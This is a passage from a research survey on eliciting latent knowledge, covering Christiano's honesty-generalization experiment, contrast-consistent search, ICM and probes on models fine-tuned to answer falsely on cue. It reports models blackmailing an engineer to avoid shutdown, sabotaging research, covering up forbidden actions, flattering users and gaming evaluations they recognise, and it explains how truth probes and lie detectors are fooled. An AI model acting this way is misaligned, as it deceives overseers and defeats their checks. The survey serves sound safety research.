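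### Forecasts made before any results

Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent. He worried most about a failure he called the "instrumental policy", in which a capable system learns to tell people what they want to hear. This failure is closely related to the human simulator. He believed it would eventually be a severe problem but didn't expect it in systems like GPT-3. He expected simple forms of it to appear well before deliberate deception, because a model can acquire this motive without long-term planning or any understanding of how its training works.

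That forecast determined how he would read the results. If existing models generalized badly, the causes would probably be more mundane than the instrumental policy, and researchers could study them immediately. If existing models generalized well, he would be more inclined to think that the instrumental policy was the main remaining reason for pessimism. So he expected the experiment to show how many other obstacles to honest answers there were, but not whether a much stronger model would adopt the instrumental policy.

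Christiano also said in advance how the results should change people's views. If models learned to make up convincing answers but did not become honest, he would consider that a real challenge to the most optimistic views about alignment, and he expected it to convince some machine-learning researchers. If honesty extended to kinds of knowledge the trainers had held out, pessimists should eventually "lighten up", and researchers would have quantities to track for early signs of trouble. But a bad result would provide little evidence about another reason for optimism, the hope that AI assistants will help people check most of the answers that matter.

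Christiano expected optimists to respond to a bad result by saying that weak models generalize badly and stronger ones will do better. He thought the result should still interest them, because the experiment uses subjects in which the model's abilities already generalize. He was sceptical of anyone who admitted that current models don't generalize well from a few categories but expected future models to do so just because they were smarter.

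Christiano's biggest concern was that the language-model version might be too easy. A model like GPT-3 learns from text that contains something very close to honest answers to questions about French, and hardly any convincing nonsense about French. The model might therefore answer questions about tone well by imitating that text. It couldn't do this for questions that no human can answer, because nobody has written the answers down.

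Christiano thought the best remedy was to use a subject that the training text doesn't cover. His example was a system that plays the video game StarCraft and can explain the game to a person without having seen any text about it. He also described a model that learns both to play Go and to answer questions in English. Trainers would teach it to answer some kinds of question about Go, such as whether a group of stones is alive or what the opponent will do, and require only plausible answers to the rest. But he thought language models were the easiest place to start, and that a good result with them would be surprising enough to justify trying the harder versions.

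He was less worried that the categories might not resemble the split between questions people can and can't answer. Researchers could try several kinds of split to learn what honesty depends on, then ask whether "humans can't answer this" was likely to matter. Anyone seriously concerned could test technical vocabulary that most bilingual people don't know.

### Measurements that a theory needs

In *My research methodology*, also from 2021, Christiano puts most of the practical work after a method has survived theoretical analysis, and the French experiment doesn't fit that order. Some of the practical work is measurement. A theoretical argument might show that an aligned system costs only a bounded amount more than an unaligned one, but it matters a great deal whether it costs 1.01 or 101 times as much. For a $100 million training run, the first means an extra $1 million and the second an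 extra $10 billion. Researchers would have to measure this factor and how it changes as models grow.

Experiments can also confirm that models can do something the method relies on, such as modelling some aspects of human preferences. Christiano considers this kind of claim unusually easy to test, because if the models of 2021 can do a task, later ones probably can too. A good result on honest reporting with GPT-3, however, might not last, because a stronger model has more knowledge it could report but can also better predict what people want to hear. Christiano's own forecast about the instrumental policy implies this too.

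The remaining use of experiments is to find failures that nobody imagined. The best outcome Christiano foresees from theory alone is a set of convincing arguments, backed by some years in which people tried and failed to tell a plausible story of failure, and an experiment could still reveal a failure they missed. He thinks it more likely, though, that experiments would show where real training differs from the theorist's picture, and that someone would then have to check whether those differences could cause a failure. He also hopes that experiments will turn up facts that make alignment easier, and he expects practical work to eventually need orders of magnitude more investment than theory.

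The French experiment tests how real models behave under a strategy that the breaker can already defeat, so it can be run before anyone finds a method that works in theory. Even a good result would leave the strategy rejected under ARC's rules, so the proposal is most useful for questions that ARC's game doesn't address, such as how often training leads to honest answers and which conditions favour them.

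### Does trained behaviour carry over?

By 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had much more evidence on how far alignment training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained older Claude models on different kinds of data to see which kinds reduced misbehaviour, averaged over three such tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

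The most direct approach was training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers used responses in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A larger set of 85 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on the dilemmas did not reduce misaligned behaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

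Less similar data worked better. One dataset contained conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. It had only 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as many as the large set of dilemmas, but it matched that set's improvement. The resulting model also did best on the audits for overall misaligned behaviour. Another experiment used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, along with stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios.

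These results partly support the optimists in Christiano's debate. Training on one kind of situation changed behaviour in another, and it worked better when it conveyed reasons as well as actions. The results also support Christiano's concern about the text a model learns from. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, and only then on examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could come to hold different values, depending on the specification in the earlier documents. As the algebra of the two reporters would lead one to expect, the later examples didn't settle how the models generalized. But the earlier documents, which researchers can control, helped to settle it, and the algebra allows for that.

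Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier assessment in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey judged that alignment training frequently fails to generalize, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow training fail to generalize, and had to try many datasets before finding ones that did better.

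None of this work tests questions that people can't check. The table compares it with Christiano's experiment and with ELK itself. The table includes *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop fixes for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery.

| | What training covers | What the test covers | Who can check the test answers |
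|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's French experiment | Grammar and definitions | Tone | Bilingual people, who give no answers about tone during training |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice, documents, stories | The AI's own conduct in dilemmas | The researchers, while they choose the training data |
| Chen and colleagues | One known failure at a time | Another benchmark, audits, larger models | The makers of the benchmarks |
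| ELK | Questions people can answer | Questions people can't answer | Nobody |

In the dilemmas, anyone can see whether the AI has blackmailed the engineer. A model trying to do right and a model trying to look good would both refrain, so the test can't distinguish them. Kutasov and colleagues could also try many datasets and keep those that lowered the rate, which is impossible when nobody knows the correct answers. They measured conduct rather than reports of knowledge. The closest they came to measuring such reports was asking models about their beliefs. The answers differed depending on whether the question was "what do you think" or "what does Claude think", and the gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

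Chen and colleagues make the same distinction. Their best fixes generalized to a benchmark they had not used for training and to models up to 4.7 times larger, but they chose these problems partly because benchmarks can measure success. They contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, and give eliciting a model's latent knowledge as an example.

Lindsey's update concerns a question closer to ELK. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the investigations that followed often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey presents this as a task for research on models' internal workings, but there are no labels against which to score an investigation's conclusions. In 2021, Christiano could attribute a bad result to mundane causes because he did not expect GPT-3 to tell people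 what they wanted to hear. The same result would be harder to interpret with models that sometimes hide what they have done.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that research on how training generalizes is promising but that its approaches could all fail together. Very capable models might come to do whatever training is most likely to reward, however developers arrange the details. He also says that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them, so a model that wanted only to be used as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Holding out a column doesn't protect against this if the model can tell that someone will grade that column too.

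## Finding truth in a network without labels, 2022 to 2026

Christiano's French experiment needs correct labels for the questions people can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth in a network without any labels. They started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, a structure few other properties share. Researchers could therefore search a network's activations for something with that structure without knowing which statements are true, and labellers' mistakes wouldn't affect the result. Burns and colleagues knew ARC's report, and described ELK as a theoretical problem about the worst case and their own version as an empirical problem on which people could make progress with existing models.

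### Contrast-consistent search

To apply their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), the researchers write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, and nobody has to record which. The researchers feed both to a language model and save the activations at the end of each text, φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "No" text.

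The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the last word is the easier difference to find. The next step, normalization, removes it. The researchers subtract the average over all "Yes" texts, μ⁺, from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺, φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Suppose the activations were a single number, that the ending "Yes" added 5 to it and "No" subtracted 5, and that truth added 1 and falsehood subtracted 1. The two texts about cats would then score 6 and −6. For the false claim in "Is 22+59=237?", the "Yes" text would score 4 and the "No" text −4. A probe on these raw numbers could detect only the ending, and would then output "yes" for both questions. The "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5. Subtracting these averages removes the effect of the ending and leaves only the effect of truth, which is 1 and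 −1 for the cats and −1 and 1 for the sum.

A linear probe then turns the normalized activations into a probability that the text is true, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to reduce the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 for everything. The confidence term prevents this because it is small only if one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The probe's final answer is "yes" if the average ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)] is above 0.5.

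| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes (0.85) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | Undecided |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No (0.15) |

The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss can't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the better one.

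### The 2022 results

They tested six language models, all small by the standards of 2026, on ten datasets covering subjects such as film reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. The main comparison was with zero-shot answering, which means asking the model the question and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. They adjusted the zero-shot answers so that half came out each way, which raised their accuracy. CCS answered 71.2 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for zero-shot answering and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on the true labels. The averages leave out one model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.

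The four-point average gain was uneven across models. It was almost 13 points on the T5 model, but on RoBERTa CCS did about two points worse than zero-shot. Without T5, the average gain would have been under two points. The more surprising result is that a search without labels did much better than chance.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS recovered anything that the model's answers did not already contain. They put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. This worked on only one model, UnifiedQA, whose zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8. But correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the drop may have come more from the unfamiliar format than from the wrong answers. CCS probes also transferred between tasks, which is better evidence that they detect something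 general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. None of the tests involved a model that was lying, because Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable set-up.

### Beyond what people know

Burns cared less about the four points than about whether a method like this could work on a model that knows more than any person. People can't label questions that are too hard for them, so a probe that needs human labels can't be trained on those questions. CCS uses no labels, so its procedure stays the same, and Burns concluded that its success on questions people can check is meaningful evidence about how it will do on questions they can't.

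The network must also represent truth in a form a probe can find. Burns expects it to, because a model that has just read several true statements should predict more of them. Keeping track of truth therefore helps it predict text, much as keeping track of a reviewer's mood does. Networks often store features like these as simple directions in their activations.

Human opinion obeys the rule about negation as well as truth does, so the human simulator is a danger here too. Burns accepted this, and suspected that the language models of 2022 represented little more than what a person would call true. But Burns expected a network to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. Researchers could find them all by repeating the search, each time asking for a direction uncorrelated with those already found. Choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information, and Burns usually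 imagined needing one to three bits. Even needing ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, seemed to leave only a small part of the original problem.

Burns proposed supplying the missing bit with questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On these, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50 per cent, because people don't know, while the feature for the model's own view should give a confident yes or no. A third candidate might be what a misaligned AI would say. The two machine candidates would disagree exactly where the misaligned one lies, and Burns guessed that a lying AI has to keep track of its lies. If so, the misaligned candidate's activations should predict the disagreements better than the honest candidate's would.

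Burns estimated a chance of about 75 to 80 per cent that future models will represent the truth of superhuman statements in this way, perhaps with some help from prompting or training. The argument assumes that the model doesn't try to hide what it represents, and none of the 2022 experiments tested that assumption.

A researcher working on ELK replied that the hypothesis was more likely than not to be true, at least for some time past human level, but that labels were a side issue. The researcher argued that if a network stores truth as a single direction, reading it off is far simpler than any of the cheating strategies in ARC's report, so ordinary training on labels with some pressure towards simplicity should find it too. Leaving out the labels won't help if the network doesn't store truth that way. The researcher was also not surprised that CCS could compete with zero-shot answers, because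 a network must represent the answer it is about to give.

### Any feature has the same loss

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is in no way special under the CCS loss. Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It need have nothing to do with the answer. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its consistency penalty is

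[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

Since h is 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence penalty is also 0. The total loss is 0, the lowest possible, and the probe's final answer is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h. For example, h could be 1 for questions with an odd number of letters and 0 for the rest. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe answers "no" with a loss of 0.

The second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. As the table above shows, swapping the two probabilities in a pair reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. Swapping them on a chosen set of questions can therefore turn a good truth probe into a probe for anything else without changing the loss. Farquhar and colleagues use a slightly different exchange, replacing p with 1 − p on the chosen questions. To do this, they first correct an asymmetry in the confidence term, under which a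 probe forced to give one constant answer would do best at 0.4 rather than 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove only that the bad probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. For example, probably no network has a direction for the number of letters in a question. Which probe training finds depends on the network, the prompt and the optimization procedure, and they see no principled argument that these favour truth.

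### Banana, shed and Alice

So they ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods had classified the unmodified reviews well, but with the extra word their accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent. The simpler methods sorted the texts by the extra word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The feature a CCS probe found depended on its random starting weights.

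The probe needs a direction that is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations, to find the extra word. Normalization doesn't remove this direction, because each word appears in half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones. It is odd that a network represents such a combination, and nobody would have predicted it from the theorem.

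The second experiment replaced the random words with a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, then gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This looks like the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether Alice's word and the answer's word are the same.

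That explanation doesn't cover the third experiment, where no opinion appears next to the question. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company, which she refuses to say because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they stayed accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the true topic. This experiment is the closest of the three to ELK, because the model had to infer what Alice would say.

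In all these experiments a probe trained on true labels did well, so the activations contained the right answer. The effect varied between models. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, a single mention of Alice's opinion was not enough to produce the effect, but repeating it several times was. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy on Chinchilla changed noticeably with the wording of the instructions, and Farquhar and colleagues could not think of a principled way to choose the wording.

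In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues proposed fixing this by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. If one cluster holds the reviews that Alice likes and another those she dislikes, subtracting each cluster's averages removes the match with her opinion, just as ordinary normalization removes the last word. The method relies on the distraction being prominent enough to form clusters.

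### What the pairs contribute

Part of the case against CCS was already in the original results. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). PCA does not use the CCS loss, yet it reached 70.1 per cent accuracy against 71.2 for CCS, so most of the performance came from constructing and normalizing the pairs. Farquhar and colleagues found the same in their own data, where CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

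Some algebra makes the agreement less mysterious. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two texts along some direction. Normalization makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

mean(s⁺²) + mean(s⁻²) − 2 · mean(s⁺s⁻).

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the last adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs. PCA finds the direction that maximizes this sum, so it already favors something like confidence and consistency. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later reformulated CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of problem PCA solves, and obtained similar accuracy with an exact solution instead of a search.

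The pairs can also fail to separate true from false when the questions have lopsided answers. In the toy example, one question had the answer "yes" and the other "no". If both answers had been "yes", the "Yes" texts would have scored 6 and 6, and normalization would have turned both scores into zeros, removing the effect of truth along with the effect of the ending. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post from August 2023, shows that a lopsided set of questions can make CCS fail. Burns and colleagues balanced all their training sets, which requires knowing the answers.

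Other critics questioned whether the probes found beliefs. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. Lie detection was still unreliable in 2026, when Cooney tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, in *Did you lie?*. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

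### Is the theorem a breaker's counterexample?

Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem shows that there are many bad reporters, but ARC's breaker couldn't use most of them as counterexamples. ARC would exclude the letter-counting probe, for example, for the same reason it excludes the reporter that says "banana" after 2022.

The breaker can do better by choosing h to be what a human would believe. This feature is confident, satisfies the negation rule and, as ARC argued in 2021, may be easier to read from a large predictor than the truth is. This is ARC's old counterexample to training on easy questions, with the CCS loss in place of the labels. ARC's verdict did not depend on the experiments, and a breaker could have rejected CCS on these grounds the day it appeared. The theorem gives a short proof of the main step in that rejection.

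The experiments bear on the step that the theorem leaves open. A defender of CCS could accept the algebra and still argue that a linear probe on a real network finds truth, because truth is unusually prominent there. From December 2022, results on ten datasets supported this argument. The experiments with Alice showed that it also requires that nothing else in the network be more prominent, and nobody knows how to check this without labels. The experiments also produced facts that a game on paper would not have, such as the close agreement between CCS and PCA and the greater resistance of a model trained to follow instructions.

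These experiments are limited as evidence about ELK. Farquhar and colleagues planted Alice's opinion at random, so it was wrong half the time, and it was easy to see when a probe tracked her opinion instead of the truth. Real human opinion is seldom wrong on a benchmark, so a probe that tracked it would score nearly as well as one that tracked the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues also rejected Burns's hope that the candidates would be few. A model that predicts internet text can use superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs obeys the rule about negation. In a companion discussion, they put the chance that consistency-based methods in general won't directly help at about 70 per cent, which leaves a considerable chance that a better one would.

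### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), a group at Anthropic and elsewhere that included Burns, published such an attempt in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples and looks for the labels that fit together best according to the model. The researchers then train the model on those labels, without probing its activations.

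Let D be the set of examples xᵢ with their labels yᵢ. The score of a labelling is

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and labels) − I(D).

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model is given all the others with their labels, and the score rises with the probability it assigns to that example's label. If the labels all follow one concept that the model has, such as "this calculation is correct", each is easy to predict from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true". Without a term like this, giving every example the same label can also score well.

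There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the algorithm builds one up step by step. It begins with a handful of examples, typically eight, with random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, removes any contradiction this causes, and recalculates U. It keeps the change if U has risen. It also keeps some changes that lower U, so that the search can escape from a poor start, but it does so less often for larger drops and later in the search.

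The contradiction count has little weight in the formula. With α at 50, the usual starting value, raising the probability of a single label from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 50 · log 1.1, about 4.8, while one contradictory pair subtracts one or two. That is probably why Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions, and why they repair these in a separate step.

They compared ICM with CCS and with training on "golden" labels, meaning the benchmark's correct answers. They used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for the maths problems and 70 billion for the rest. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

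| Task | ICM | Training on labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer right, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 63.0 |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowd workers) | 53.0 |
| Blog posts: which of two did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) | not tested |

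The blog post task matters most for ELK because people are bad at it. Five annotators got 60 per cent of the test examples right, and training on human labels did not bring out the model's full ability. ICM almost matched the golden labels, which here come from what the bloggers reported about themselves rather than from human judgement. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

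In another test, they corrupted correct labels at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models learned less from these than from ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM draws out a concept the model already has, and its mistakes come from that concept.

ICM can't find a concept that the task doesn't make salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. In their announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, they add that ICM doesn't work with long inputs because the model has to see many examples at once. They also think people will still have to describe the task and check that the model interprets it as intended.

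### Criticism in 2026

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM were necessary. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between zero-shot answers and prompts full of golden labels, depending on the dataset. The examples seem mostly to help the model recognise what kind of task it faces. A low-compute procedure that fed the model's predictions back to it as examples and removed contradictions closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. With about ten times more training data, golden labels again gave better results, presumably because large training runs teach the model new things.

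They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule, which they adopted from Wen and colleagues, groups the answers to a question by their true labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the dataset includes London, Rome and Moscow among the wrong answers. The rule forces all three to share a label, so if the model recognizes one as false, it gets the others right too. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to 46, and without labels nobody would know when to stop the run.

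Much the same group then tried to make such methods fail. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that the usual benchmarks are too easy because no other feature in them is more prominent than truth, their labels are balanced, and every question has an answer. They replaced ICM with the procedure that needs less compute, and also tested CCS, PCA and probes trained on easier labelled questions.

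When they added to each maths problem a character who agreed with one randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation or a change of tense reduced accuracy much less. They also used real political statements, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, and told the model in the prompt to judge accuracy. All the methods except some combinations of PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. This supports Farquhar and colleagues with a distraction that occurs naturally in real data.

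Burns's way of telling the model's view from the human one relies on confidence being a sign of knowledge. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. A good method should give the value judgements middling scores, but every unsupervised method was about as confident about them as about the maths, or more so. The substitute for ICM marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, in effect picking out the consistent opinions of one kind of person.

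Probes trained with labels sometimes did better than unsupervised methods. One test was to spot malicious computer commands after training on almost only harmless ones. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger of two models, while no unsupervised method got above 0.75. On the smaller model, the labelled probe reached only 0.67. Combining labelled and unsupervised methods, or averaging over many probes, helped only sometimes.

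### The well-informed human

All these tests can catch a probe that reads the opinion of an ordinary person. They are much worse at catching one that reads the opinion of an expert who sees only what the evaluators see.

| Test | Ordinary person's opinion | Well-informed person's opinion | What the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CCS loss | Low | Low | Low |
| TruthfulQA | Often wrong | Right | Right |
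| Blog authors | About 60 per cent | Higher, if the person has studied many blogs | About 80 per cent |
| Confidence on questions too hard for most people | Near 50/50 | Often confident | Confident |
| A photograph taped over the vault's camera | "The diamond is there" | "The diamond is there" | "The diamond is gone" |

Except for those on blog posts, the experiments score answers against what careful people have agreed on, so a perfect simulation of careful people gets a perfect score. TruthfulQA is hard for a model that repeats popular errors, but the researchers who wrote its questions knew the right answers. The blog posts go beyond the annotators, but they require familiarity with how men and women write, which a person might acquire by reading enough blogs. ARC's breaker similarly replaced the reporter that copies an observer with one that can use every human trick.

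Burns's test with very hard questions would rule out a simulator of any actual person, because all experts are uncertain about some questions, but it would not rule out a simulator of a hypothetical person who has learned everything the model has learned and is watching the same screen. Burns suggested prompting a model as though a truthful superhuman speaker might have written the text, so that the model would represent what such a speaker believes. If the model simulates a speaker who knows a great deal but sees only the camera feed, that speaker could be confident and correct about every hard physics question and still be fooled by the photograph.

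ICM has no defence against this either. Mutual predictability favours labels that a single point of view would produce, which includes a consistent expert's labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, treats the pretrained model as the prior that determines which sets of answers count as likely. The model learned what is likely from human writing. In 2022, Burns and colleagues raised a similar objection to methods that, like ICM, build on a model's outputs, since the model learned to produce them by imitating people.

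The researcher who replied to Burns suggested testing on a program that plays Go and hasn't learned from human sentences. Such a program would have much less reason to represent human opinion, so if a probe read its judgement of a position, it would be much harder to argue that the probe had found a simulated person's opinion instead. Burns agreed and was already thinking about such tests. But CCS needs a statement together with its negation, and there is no obvious way to give a pair of statements about the game to a program that takes board positions as input.

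## Language models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Burns and colleagues had no lying model to test. Training a model to answer falsely is one way to get one, and Mallen, Brumley and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (December 2023). They fine-tuned existing language models, which means they trained them further on a small special dataset. The resulting models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a fallible rule when it contained "Bob". This Alice is reliable, unlike the one whose opinions misled the probes of Farquhar and colleagues.

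### Alice and Bob

The twelve datasets contain questions with two possible answers. Five cover arithmetic (addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition). The others cover capital cities, the hemisphere and population of cities, authors, science, the mood of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset has its own rule for Bob, and each question has a difficulty rating.

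Suppose Bob adds by finding the correct sum and raising its first digit by one. Asked whether 31 + 42 = 83, the model should answer "no" for Alice, since the sum is 73, and "yes" for Bob. Asked whether 31 + 42 = 95, it should answer "no" for both. Bob is wrong only some of the time, so reversing his answers would not recover the truth.

Bob takes the place of the deceived observer in ARC's vault.

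| In the vault | In the quirky models |
|---|---|
| Situations an observer can label | Easy questions with Alice's name |
| Situations in which the observer goes wrong | Hard questions with Bob's name |
| What the observer believes | The answer Bob's rule gives |
| What the predictor knows | The answer the model gives for Alice |

The last row shows the main advantage of the design. Researchers find out whether the model can answer one of Bob's questions by asking it the same question with Alice's name.

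Mallen and colleagues ran five transfer tests, each with a probe trained on one part of the data and scored on another. In the most demanding test, the probe was trained on Alice's easy questions and scored on Bob's hard ones, so both the name and the difficulty changed. They compared several ways of fitting a linear probe, with and without labels, and included random probes as a baseline because a direction can separate two classes by chance. The best method was logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe to labelled examples, on pairs of texts like those CCS uses.

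Their main score compares the probe with the model's own answers. Let A be the AUROC of the model's answers in Alice's contexts, B the AUROC of its answers in Bob's, and P the AUROC of the probe in Bob's. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

G = (P − B)/(A − B).

If the model scored 0.90 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half the gap. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap when only the context changed, and 75 per cent when the questions were also harder than those the probe was trained on. In the example above, these would be AUROCs of about 0.86 and 0.80. Both percentages are averages, so a probe may still do badly on some datasets.

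The probes worked best in the middle layers, where they usually tracked the correct answer regardless of what the model output. So these models contain a direction that separates right from wrong answers in much the same way whichever name is in the prompt. Training the models to answer wrongly for Bob did not erase this direction. ARC's game could not have settled this in advance, because its rules allow both networks that keep such a direction and networks that don't.

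### Why the layer matters

Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe trained on Alice's questions could have learned either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same on those questions.

Jayabahu isolated the ambiguity in a simpler game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Each round uses a new pair of code letters so that a probe cannot simply read off the letter the model is about to produce. By rewarding the desired answers, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to give rivals the false answer every time. A probe trained only on ally rounds reached an AUROC of 1.000 on rival rounds at some earlier layers, but averaged 0.006 at the last one. The probe's predictions at the last layer were almost perfectly reversed, so it would score 1 − 0.006 = 0.994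 as a detector of the answer the game prescribes.

A probe trained on ally and rival rounds together scored 1.000 at the last layer too. But this method needs labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which overseers don't have if they haven't detected that the model is lying. The second probe also had about twice as much training data as the first, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two labels.

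Overseers also can't find the right probe by checking it on honest answers. In another experiment, Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and compared two probes, one trained under that prompt and the other under a reference prompt. Both classified every held-out ally example correctly. On the same rival rounds, the probe trained under the deception prompt scored 0.080 and the one trained under the reference prompt scored 0.986.

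The advantage of middle layers has therefore appeared in two quite different set-ups, but it is only a pattern observed in a handful of models. Anyone who relies on it has to assume that the next model also computes the truth before its false answer.

### Changes of context other than a name

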